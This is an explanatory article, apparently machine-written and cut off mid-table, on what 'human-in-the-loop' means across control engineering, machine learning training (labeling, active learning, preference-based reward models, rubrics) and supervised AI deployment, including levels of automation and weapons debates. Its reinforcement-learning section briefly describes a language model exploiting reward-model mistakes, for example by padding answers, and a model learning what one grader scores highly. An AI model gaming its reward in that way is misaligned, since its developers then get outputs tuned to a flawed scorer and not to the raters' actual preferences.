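# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI systems: the meaning of the term and its use in design, medicine, law and engineering

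## Human operators in feedback loops

"Human-in-the-loop" describes arrangements in which a person takes part in the work of an automatic system. The phrase comes from control engineering, where the person was often a pilot. A pilot who lands an aircraft by hand changes what the machine does in the next second. People who build and regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now use the phrase for a much wider set of jobs, including some without that immediate effect, such as labeling photographs from which a computer program learns or checking a machine-drafted contract before a client signs it.

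Published definitions of the term differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for people who review and approve actions before a system executes them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a looser definition, under which human input need only enter the process "at some level", and calls it too vague to mean anything in practice. It also attributes some of the confusion to the everyday idiom, in which someone kept "in the loop" receives information and normally does nothing with it. In a control loop, the signal travels back to where it started, and a person inside the loop has to act.

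### The person as a part of the loop

A feedback loop measures a system's output and uses the measurement to change what the system does next. In a furnace with a thermostat, for example, a sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the reading with the desired value and turns the burner up or down based on the difference, called the "error". The sensor then measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats.

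A person can act as the controller in a feedback loop. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the example of a technician who regulates an industrial oven. The technician reads a gauge, decides whether the oven is too hot, turns a dial and reads the gauge again. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, adds the examples of steering a car, flying an aircraft and directing air traffic. For engineering purposes, Bekey treats the person as a device that converts sensory input into muscle movements.

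Researchers began to study the person as part of a feedback loop in the mid-twentieth century. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three equal phases. In the middle phase, roughly 1955 to 1970, researchers turned from designing dials and levers to modeling the whole closed loop, including the operator. *The Man-Machine System Concept* (McRuer and Krendel, 1962) defines its subject as a closed-loop control system made up of a machine and "an actively participating human operator". The operator has to participate actively because one who only watches leaves the loop open.

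### How much the person should do

Richard Smith wrote "Man in the Loop" (1967), a volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, for the aerospace company General Dynamics under a NASA contract. Smith's basic question is how much the person should participate, and he concedes that designers had not always answered it by scientific analysis.

Early aircraft were unstable and needed a pilot's constant corrections to keep flying. Autopilots later took over that work, and the pilot's main role became managing the aircraft's systems. Missiles, by contrast, were developed with nobody in the loop, partly because their failures were so catastrophic. By 1967 engineers were removing some of the automation from missile systems so that a person could take part.

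Often a pilot is aboard for some other reason, such as to select a target or to land. Convention then gives the pilot command, and a pilot in command needs enough information to judge the situation and a way to interrupt any automatic function. Smith's most lasting point is probably that a pilot who is to take over a loop must already be following it. He reasons that since the pilot has to follow the loop as closely as if the vehicle depended on it, designers may as well make the vehicle depend on it. The slightly perverse result is that pilots are given jobs that automatic systems could have done efficiently.

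People need time to adapt. A new operator has to find out how strongly and how early to react, which Smith says can take up to 15 to 30 seconds, a delay that can be fatal in an emergency. Bekey gives two to five seconds for a jet pilot whose stability augmentation (automatic assistance that steadies the aircraft) has just failed. The figures need not conflict, because Smith's range is an upper limit for building a control strategy, while Bekey's pilot is already flying the aircraft and has to change an existing one.

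Smith considered two roles for the pilot of a rocket booster. Under full manual control, the pilot would have to steady the rocket on all three axes of rotation while the correct response changed from one stage of flight to the next. Smith thought people could do this only marginally at best. He preferred a system that is stable by itself and that the pilot can monitor, assist, interrupt or command. For example, the pilot might ease the steering when air pressure on the rocket is greatest, since an automatic system that fights the buffeting can increase the load on the structure. This arrangement resembles what later writers call human-on-the-loop supervision, but it is stricter because Smith wanted the pilot to monitor actively or take part throughout the flight. He expected the handover to work if the pilot was already making control movements in parallel with the automatic system.

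### A mathematical model of the operator

Engineers already had equations for gyroscopes and engines, and they wanted one for the pilot. For fairly slow movements Smith gives the following, an approach that Bekey credits McRuer and Krendel with pioneering:

$$Y = K e^{-j\omega\tau}\,\frac{T_L j\omega + 1}{(T_N j\omega + 1)(T_I j\omega + 1)}$$

*Y* is the operator's output relative to the error the operator sees. The symbol ω is how fast the error swings back and forth, in radians per second, where a full cycle is about 6.3 radians. The symbol *j*, the square root of minus one, lets a single expression represent both the size and the timing of a response.

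| Part of the equation | What it represents | Usual values |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | Gain: how strongly the operator reacts to an error of a given size | 1 to 100 |
| $e^{-j\omega\tau}$ | Reaction delay: the time that senses, nerves and brain need before the muscles receive a command | τ between 0.1 and 0.2 second |
| $T_L j\omega + 1$ | Lead, or anticipation: the operator reacts to how fast the error is changing as well as to its size | *T<sub>L</sub>* between 0 and 2.5 seconds |
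| $T_I j\omega + 1$ | Lag, or smoothing: the operator favours slow, steady corrections over quick ones | *T<sub>I</sub>* between 0 and 20 seconds |
| $T_N j\omega + 1$ | Muscle lag: the limb responds gradually to the command | *T<sub>N</sub>* between 0.1 and 0.6 second, commonly 0.1 |

Operators adjust their gain, lead and lag without conscious effort until the loop is stable and the errors are small. If the machine becomes more sensitive, the operator reacts less strongly and the loop as a whole behaves much as before. Reaction delay differs between people, but in the experiments that Smith cites it stayed nearly constant whatever the machine or the signal.

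The equation describes only an operator who sees nothing but the error, tracks an unpredictable signal and controls no more than two axes. It cannot predict the response to a single sudden jump. Engineers add a "remnant" to cover the behaviour the equation misses. People also do things the equation does not represent. Smith notes that an ordinary controller reacts to the present error, while a person compares the desired state with the state that will come about if nobody acts, and plans accordingly.

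### Why delay limits control

If the error oscillates at 3 radians per second, each cycle takes about 2.1 seconds. A reaction delay of 0.2 second then puts the operator's correction 0.6 radian (3 × 0.2) behind the error, which is about 34 degrees, or nearly a tenth of a cycle. A muscle lag of 0.1 second adds 17 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 3 × 0.1. The correction therefore trails the error by about 51 degrees before the vehicle responds.

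A correction helps only while it opposes the error. If the delays around the loop add up to half a cycle (180 degrees), each correction arrives after the error has reversed and makes the new error larger. If the signal also returns at full strength, the oscillation sustains itself.

The vehicle also uses up part of the allowance, because its heading lags the control stick by 90 degrees when the stick sets a rate of turn. Together with the operator's 51 degrees, this leaves a margin of 39 degrees at 3 radians per second and none at about 5.4. Anticipation can restore some of the margin. With *T<sub>L</sub>* at half a second, the lead term recovers about 56 degrees at 3 radians per second. But lead can never recover more than 90 degrees, while the lag from a fixed delay keeps growing with frequency. At 10 radians per second, a 0.2-second delay alone adds 115 degrees of lag. An operator can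 stay stable by reacting more weakly, but this leaves fast errors uncorrected.

Bekey describes a harder case, in which the stick sets an acceleration or the task otherwise puts two such accumulating steps into the loop. Those two steps alone use up the full 180 degrees, so the operator has to anticipate just to keep the system stable. Bekey adds that a skill takes longer to learn when the task requires more complex mathematical operations of the operator.

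The Space Shuttle ran into this limit on the last free flight of its approach and landing tests. The first four landings, on a dry lakebed, had gone well. On the fifth, the pilot aimed for a precise spot on a runway, and the nose began to pitch up and down as each correction fed the next swing. John Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing*, found that the pilot was moving the controller at about half a cycle per second, close to the 3 radians per second of the worked case. The control system may have contributed up to 0.38 second of delay, or about 65 degrees of lag at that frequency. The wing surfaces were also moving as fast as the software allowed, which added roughly 50 degrees more. Smith's analysis assumed the pilot had no delay, so a real pilot's reaction time would add to these figures.

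### Testing a system with people before building it

The shuttle oscillation also led to a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which a real person operates a simulated machine. Riley and Miller (1980), in *Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays on the Occurrence*, put two astronauts, two research pilots and a simulation engineer into a moving cockpit driven by a computer model of the shuttle. The model began with almost no delay in its controls, and the researchers added delay in steps of about 31 milliseconds. Each subject spent a minute keeping a target aircraft in the sights while the target appeared to grow, which encouraged the subject to react more strongly, as pilots do just before touchdown. Oscillations appeared when the added delay came close to that of the real vehicle. They became more frequent with more delay and vanished with less. Because the study used only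 five subjects and a tracking task instead of a landing, it shows that delay alone can cause oscillation, but not how delay compares with other causes. Riley and Miller also report that during the actual flight, the shuttle stopped oscillating when the pilot let go of the controller. According to Powers, in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, NASA responded with easier landing procedures and a filter that adapts to the movement of the stick.

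Riley and Miller were diagnosing a vehicle that had already flown, but designers more often use simulation beforehand. Geisler (1959), in *The Use of Man-Machine Simulation in the Design of Control Systems*, recommended it for US Air Force systems that planned and directed resources, because designers had to specify them long before use. Bekey considered simulation essential for piloted vehicles, since nobody should first encounter hazardous conditions in the real vehicle. The simulation has to run in real time because the operator cannot be sped up, and researchers have to repeat each trial because people's performance varies between attempts.

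Belsley (1963), in *Man-Machine System Simulation for Flight Vehicles*, insisted on using "man himself as the controlling element" rather than an equation to represent him. Even crude equipment could produce useful results. In one study he describes, three test pilots flew simulated landing approaches by watching a line on an oscilloscope, and the lowest speeds they found comfortable agreed with flight tests to within 3 knots for four aircraft configurations. The agreement held only where the difficulty of controlling altitude set the lowest comfortable speed. Poor visibility from the cockpit, for instance, would have raised that speed in actual flight.

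Richard Smith recommended equations for the early design work and simulation for the detail. Test pilots would fly each phase many times and rate the system from 1 (excellent) to 10 (catastrophic), and engineers would change the instruments and the automatic assistance until the ratings fell between 1 and 3. Ratings can capture differences between systems that tracking scores miss. Bekey notes that pilots may make similar errors on two systems but judge them very differently, possibly because one demands far more effort. A pilot in a simulator, however, knows there is no danger. Smith could not say how much this mattered, though experience with trained and motivated subjects had been satisfactory.

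### From control loops to AI systems

In this original sense, a person is in the loop when their action feeds back into the system and changes its next state in time to be useful. Whether someone working with AI meets these conditions depends partly on the kind of system and the stage of its life cycle.

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, classifications or text. Most models today learn to do this from data. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers using examples. Testing systematically assesses what the model can do and where it fails, before or after release. Deployment is the period in which people use the trained model for real tasks. A generative tool is an AI system that produces text, images, interfaces or other artefacts on request. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using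 tools such as a web browser, with little instruction between steps.

Wilson and colleagues accept that some training arrangements contain a genuine loop, because people give feedback, the model changes and people respond to the changed model. They deny that deployed decision systems have such a loop and would drop the metaphor there. Other researchers still use the metaphor. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* describes people and AI systems as sharing one control loop around a task, and warns against reducing the human role to a fixed checkpoint. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define the control of AI as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop".

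Much of this disagreement depends on what happens after the person acts. When a nurse overrules an AI system's recommendation about which patient to treat first, the decision affects the patients but doesn't change the model's next recommendation unless someone feeds it back to the model. When a person refuses a step that an agent has proposed, the agent has to continue from that refusal, and its next step may well be different. Wilson and colleagues' objection therefore applies well to the nurse's case but less well to the agent's.

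## Human work in training, testing and adjusting a model

In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, "human-in-the-loop" usually means human work on the model itself. *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to any machine learning method that uses a person at any stage. *Closing the AI-Loop*, a review of such methods, covers both people who help train or test a model and people who take part in its decisions.

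In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) traces the term "human-in-the-loop" from the control of machines to machine learning, where he counts hiring workers to label data as a simple form of it. Labeling data only loosely resembles controlling a machine. A label changes what the system does later, but it may take weeks to reach the model, and the person who supplied it may never see the finished system.

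### Labeling examples

An annotator labels the data from which a model learns, typically by looking at one item at a time and supplying the answer that the model should give. Manning's *Introduction to Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* describes people who spent thousands of hours marking pedestrians and moving vehicles in recordings from a self-driving car's sensors. Developers then train a model to reproduce the marks, a method called supervised learning.

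Suppose a model sorts street photographs into those that contain a pedestrian and those that don't. For each photograph, it outputs two probabilities that add up to 1. The training program compares these with the annotator's label and computes a "loss", a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's label. If the label is "pedestrian" and the model gave that answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.55 it is 0.60, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process with more labeled photographs.

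A model uses the same internal numbers for every prediction, so each label slightly changes how it treats photographs that nobody has labeled. Mistakes and ambiguities in labeling affect its predictions for those photographs too. If annotators aren't told whether to count a cyclist as a pedestrian, some will and others won't, and the model will learn an unintended mixture of the two policies.

According to Rahwan, major advances in computer vision relied on datasets labeled by hired annotators. Dellermann and colleagues cite a medical example, the LUNA16 collection of lung scans, which relies on human annotations. They also list choosing which features of the data a model should use and tuning its settings as human tasks, but newer methods have partly automated both.

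### Active learning

Labels cost money, and many of them only confirm what the model already predicts correctly. Active learning is a way to buy fewer of them by letting a program choose which items a person should label:

1. Annotators label a small batch of items, and developers train a first model on it.
2. The model makes a prediction for every item in a large unlabeled collection, and a program scores each prediction for uncertainty.
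3. Annotators label the items with the highest scores.
4. Developers retrain the model on all the labels so far and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model stops improving.

A common uncertainty score is entropy, measured in bits:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to label *i*. With two possible labels, entropy runs from 0, when the model gives one label a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when it gives both the same probability. For one photograph, the model's probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or 0.47 bits. For a second, they might be 0.55 and 0.45, which gives 0.55 × 0.86 + 0.45 × 1.15, or 0.99 bits. The program sends the second photograph to the annotator.

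Apart from the unit, entropy is the average loss the model would incur on an item if its own probabilities were accurate. The method's weakness is that these probabilities may be wrong. A model trained on very few photographs of wheelchairs might give "no pedestrian" a probability of 0.99 whenever someone is using one. Those photographs would score only 0.08 bits, so the program would skip them, even though the model would learn most from them. A photograph too blurred to interpret can score close to 1 bit however many annotators look at it. Adding some randomly chosen items guards against missing cases like the wheelchair photographs, but it reduces the labelling work saved.

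In active learning, the annotator takes part in a feedback loop but doesn't control it. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) describes the person as an "oracle" who provides answers on request while the system controls the learning. Lawyers who sort documents for a lawsuit and designers who judge an optimization program's proposals often work with algorithms of this kind.

### Who chooses the examples

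*Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, a survey by Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023), classifies methods by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system controls it. In interactive machine learning, users and the system work together more closely, and in machine teaching, a person who knows the subject is in control. A practical way to tell the three apart is to ask who chooses the examples.

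| Method | Who chooses the examples | What the person sees | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | A program, usually by uncertainty | The items the program selects | A label for each |
| Interactive machine learning | User and program, in short turns | The model's latest predictions | Corrections, new examples or other feedback |
| Machine teaching | A subject expert | The model's progress on each part of the task | A planned set of examples and concepts |

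With the street photographs, an interactive user might notice that the model misses people under umbrellas, correct five cases and check the new predictions a moment later. A machine teacher, who needs no training in machine learning, would plan more. A road-safety expert, for instance, might split the task into finding people, judging their distance and predicting whether they will step into the road, then choose examples for each part. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* compares this with programming, where engineers divide a problem into pieces and keep a record of each version. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues treat curriculum learning as a separate approach, in which experts impose a structure on the examples, such as putting easy ones before hard ones.

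The categories overlap in practice. Rahwan's example of interactive machine learning is an email user marking a message as spam, which he describes more specifically as active learning. But the user decides which messages to mark, so if the distinction depends on who chooses the examples, this is interactive learning. The opposite happens with learning from human preferences, the method behind modern chatbots. *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024) places it under interactive machine learning because people give feedback throughout, but they rarely choose what they judge.

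### Testing a model against human judgment

In testing, people supply the standard that a model's output is compared with, and the model doesn't change unless developers act on the result. For tasks with a correct answer, annotators label a set of items that developers keep out of training, because a model trained on those items could score well by memorizing the answers.

Suppose a model makes 20 errors on 400 test photographs. Its estimated error rate *p* is 5%. Another 400 photographs would give a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% margin for this kind of chance variation is

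$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

or about 2 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 3% and 7%. Halving the margin would take four times as many photographs, 1,600 in all.

This margin assumes that the annotators were right. If they mislabeled 8 of the 400 photographs, the model might have been correct on all eight and made only 12 real errors, or it might have repeated the annotators' mistakes on all eight, for a total of 28. The error rate could therefore be anywhere between 3% and 7% before allowing for chance, so wrong labels on 2% of the items can distort the result as much as the small sample can. The overall rate can also hide a serious weakness, since a model could miss all five wheelchair users in the set and still have an error rate of 5%.

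Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no single correct answer. For these, human raters score or compare the model's outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), raters directed by the AI company OpenAI scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and recorded specific faults, including invented facts and content unsuitable for a customer assistant. They also compared responses from different models, which gives a "win rate", the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's output to another's.

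Raters often disagree. In the 2022 work, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices between two options. If every rater had the same chance of siding with the majority on every pair, 72.6% agreement would put that chance at about 84%. Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would then contradict about one in six individual judgments. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how well any model could score.

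Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues note that in earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Raters sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. If seven of ten raters consider a piece of medical advice suitably cautious and three consider it evasive, a majority vote discards the minority's view. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) lists among the field's open questions whether to treat such disagreement as noise or as information.

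### Turning comparisons into a reward

Developers can also use raters' judgments to change a model. A large language model first learns to continue text, which doesn't by itself make it a useful assistant. Lambert gives one such model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments about internet gambling law and plant breeding. A model that has been through a later stage of adjustment, called post-training, gives his name and dates in office, then stops.

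Developers use answers written by people as examples for a model to imitate. But recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one, and choosing the better of two answers is often easier than scoring either. In learning from human preferences, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number called its reward.

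To connect rewards with choices, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the two rewards. Chess ratings use the same idea, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Equal rewards predict an even split. If A's reward is higher by 1, the formula predicts that the rater will prefer A 73% of the time.

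The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With a gap of 1 between the rewards, the loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers A and 1.31 if the rater prefers B. The training program widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second, and the adjustment is almost three times as strong for the unexpected choice (0.73 against 0.27). Over many comparisons, the adjustments balance when 73% of raters choose A, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73–27 split.

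However, the same split can arise when every rater finds the answers close and many could have gone either way, or when 27% of them firmly prefer B. The reward gap is 1 in both cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the Bradley-Terry model does not imply that human values really form a single scale. The model is a convenient way to turn comparisons into something a program can optimize. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, and a reward of 4 means nothing on its own.

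The next stage changes the language model through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely, so no rater has to be present. Since the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, the language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by padding answers if raters tended to choose longer ones. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected answer in the comparisons was obviously bad, the model may learn about format and when to refuse but not about subtle untruths.

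### The systems of 2017 and 2022

The approach spread from two earlier pieces of work. In one of them, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. Raters saw pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Each response took three to five seconds on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the program to perform almost as well as one trained on the tasks' real scoring rules. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

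The results were more striking on tasks that had no scoring rule. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which members of the research team made in under an hour. Because the team made the comparisons, the result is weak evidence of what untrained raters could achieve on such a task.

Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and keeps a single mistake from dominating the training. They trained several reward models and showed raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This is active learning based on disagreement between models rather than entropy, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

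Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as training proceeds. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons gave no useful information about behaviour that the program had not yet developed. Like the pilot whose corrections arrive too late, a rater can end up responding to a system that has since changed, though the remedy here is more comparisons, not faster ones.

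Ouyang and colleagues brought the method to general-purpose language models. They hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that partly measured how well candidates spotted harmful content. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's outputs for another 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The team could in principle have repeated the cycle continuously, but most comparisons were of outputs from before reinforcement learning, so raters judged relatively few answers from the model they were shaping.

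Raters preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one of a model's internal numbers) to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. A separate group of raters who had supplied no training data showed about the same preference, so the model hadn't just picked up the first group's quirks. But the second group came from the same vendors, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and not to human values in general.

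### How far AI feedback and automatic checks have replaced raters

According to Lambert, when developers first trained language models this way, people were the only reliable source of both good answers and judgments, but that changed quickly. In AI feedback, another model, called a judge, makes the comparison that a human rater would have made. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of one from a leading AI model at less than a cent.

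Organizing human work also takes time. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches. The early batches are used largely to settle the instructions and are often partly discarded, and buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. A small contract costs around \$500,000.

Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, was an early large-scale use of AI feedback. People write a list of principles. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using those principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then chooses between pairs of answers using a principle from the list, and these choices replace human comparisons in training the reward model. People influence the training through the wording of the principles, and one sentence may guide many thousands of comparisons.

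How far AI has replaced people depends on the task. Lambert reports that AI models now write most of the example answers used in training, because they do this better than most people can at that scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence conflicts on comparisons between answers. Academic studies find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Some of the research favours giving difficult items to people and the rest to a model. The largest companies publish little about this practice, so it is hard to say how common it is among them.

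Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but leaves bias in place. If an AI judge favours long answers, a hundred times as many of its comparisons will only teach the model that preference more precisely. However, Lambert also lists biases in human raters, who tend to favour flattery, wordiness and certain kinds of formatting, and the model can learn these preferences too.

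Lambert notes that model judges tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites evidence that a single judge's verdict can depend on the order and length of the answers, and can vary when researchers repeat the test. Developers have often smoothed out disagreement between people, but the paper proposes using several model judges during training and treating the spread of their scores as part of the signal.

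Some tasks need no judge of quality, because a program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with a known solution and use the result as the reward. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), such rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check, while rewards from preferences apply broadly but can be opaque. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that, besides correctness, developers may also want to reward style, consistency or a suitable length, and they have to decide how much each should count.

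Developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit grading criteria, for open-ended tasks. *RubricHub* (2026) presents them as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no clear right answer. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and the other five are principles, such as clarity. A judge marks each criterion, and a program combines the marks into one reward. If three criteria are weighted 5, 3 and 2, for instance, an answer that meets the first and third might earn 7 out of 10.

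In theory this is a good use of expertise, because a doctor who writes the criteria for a medical question can influence the grading of every answer to it. But writing a separate rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, and models increasingly write rubrics too. One set of instructions in Lambert's book has a model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria based on a science question and an ideal answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies producing good rubrics at scale as the main difficulty, and describes methods that extract criteria from existing comparisons. If people made those comparisons, the criteria still indirectly reflect their judgment.

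A recent experiment shows how little direct human rating such training can involve. *Rubricon* (2026) used machine-generated rubrics to train a language model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with grading criteria written by experts. On 500 other prompts, graded by the experts' criteria, the model scored higher at every stage measured than one trained with rubrics from a competing method. An AI model applied the criteria, so people did not rate the answers themselves. The same AI model graded answers in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that grader tends to score highly. The experiment compared the two rubric methods only with each other, so it doesn't show how much either loses compared with training on the experts' own criteria.

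Overall, people have moved away from routine comparisons and towards setting standards. They write principles and test problems, establish correct answers, and judge the cases that models handle badly. Lambert expects that AI feedback will never completely replace human data, even in testing, where AI feedback is cheapest to use.

### Influence without individual decisions

All of this work acts on the model rather than on particular cases. Someone who marks pedestrians in photographs can affect how a car responds on every later journey, but isn't in the car to make it brake. Dellermann and colleagues describe people who train image classifiers "without being involved in the end solution". *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* similarly describes human input as guiding the model towards better results while the AI system still controls the decision process.

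Most annotators and raters help to train a model but do not act on its individual outputs. A rater who preferred cautious medical answers may have made thousands of later answers more cautious, but cannot know when one of them is wrong for the patient who receives it, and cannot stop it. An email user who presses the spam button is a partial exception, because the same click removes a message and helps to train the filter.

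## Approving decisions and supervising a running system

In law, defence and management, "human in the loop" usually refers to a person who takes part in a system's decisions during deployment. Unlike a rater, a bank employee who has to approve every loan can stop a particular bad one, and a supervisor watching warehouse robots can halt one that is about to hit a shelf. Much of the vocabulary comes from the debate about autonomous weapons.

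### Weapons in, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch divided robotic weapons into three classes in *Losing Humanity* (2012). A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without human input.

Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean both out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons with very limited supervision. The power to override an attack is of little use to an operator who has only half a second to call it off. Classifying a weapon therefore depends on how much time the operator has to intervene, as well as on their authority to do so.

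Campaigners and diplomats have since argued about a broader standard, "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that by 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu find wide support for the idea but no agreed definition, and the United States has criticized the term as subjective and ambiguous. In a philosophical account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven require that the mechanism producing an action respond to reasons for and against it, and that someone be answerable for that mechanism. A weapon that would strike a building no matter who had just walked in seems to fail the first requirement, even if an officer approved the strike an hour earlier.

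### From approval to veto

Engineers had a finer scale than the three weapon classes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set it out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), building on Sheridan's earlier work:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
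| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

They applied the scale separately to gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore rate high on the scale for one function and low for another. An air traffic system might filter radar signals with no human help but leave every instruction to the controller.

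Levels 5 and 6 may produce the same results when the person is attentive, but they differ when the person is absent. Suppose a hospital system proposes 1,000 drug orders, 20 of them harmful, and the responsible pharmacist is away for 5% of them. On average, 50 orders go unseen, one of them harmful. At level 5, all 50 wait, so 49 patients get the right drug late. At level 6, all 50 go through, including the harmful one. Which level is better depends on how much harm the delay does. Waiting for approval is a nuisance for a loan applicant but dangerous in a car that needs to brake.

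### Necessary for every output, or able to change one

On the scale, moving from level 5 to level 6 gives the machine one more increment of authority. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this move also gives the person a different kind of role. They compare an approval requirement to a gate, which must open before anything gets through, and a veto to a switch, which can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

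Their definitions concern a person, H, and a decision process, P. H is in the loop if and only if, without H's contribution, no run of P can "effectively generate a decision output". H is on the loop if and only if two conditions hold:

- Every default run of P effectively produces an output. A default run is what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes.
- In some possible run, H intervenes and thereby prevents, modifies or overrides what would otherwise be the output, or P itself.

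Both definitions add that H has the role because of these facts. "Decision" here means any output, including a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of text.

Unlike the control engineers' sense of the term, this one doesn't require feedback. In Baum and Laux's sense, a nurse is in the loop if no patient moves up the queue until the nurse confirms it, even if the model never receives the nurse's decision. A judge who passes sentence with the help of a computed risk score is also in the loop, though some researchers prefer to call this arrangement AI-in-the-loop. The definitions avoid Wilson and colleagues' objection that deployed decision systems contain no real loop, but only by dropping the requirement for feedback, which gave the loop its name.

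A supervisor can act like an approver in individual cases. If a supervisor overrides three of a system's 1,000 decisions, those three outcomes depended on that person, just as they would have on an approver who refused them. But the other 997 decisions would have gone ahead without the supervisor, whereas none of the 1,000 would have gone ahead without an approver in a system that required one.

### Supervising during, after and in advance

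A supervisor doesn't have to be watching live. Baum and Laux distinguish three timings:

| Timing | What the person does | Effect on the decision now being made |
|---|---|---|
| During operation ("synchronous") | Monitors the system and can intervene at once | Can prevent or change it |
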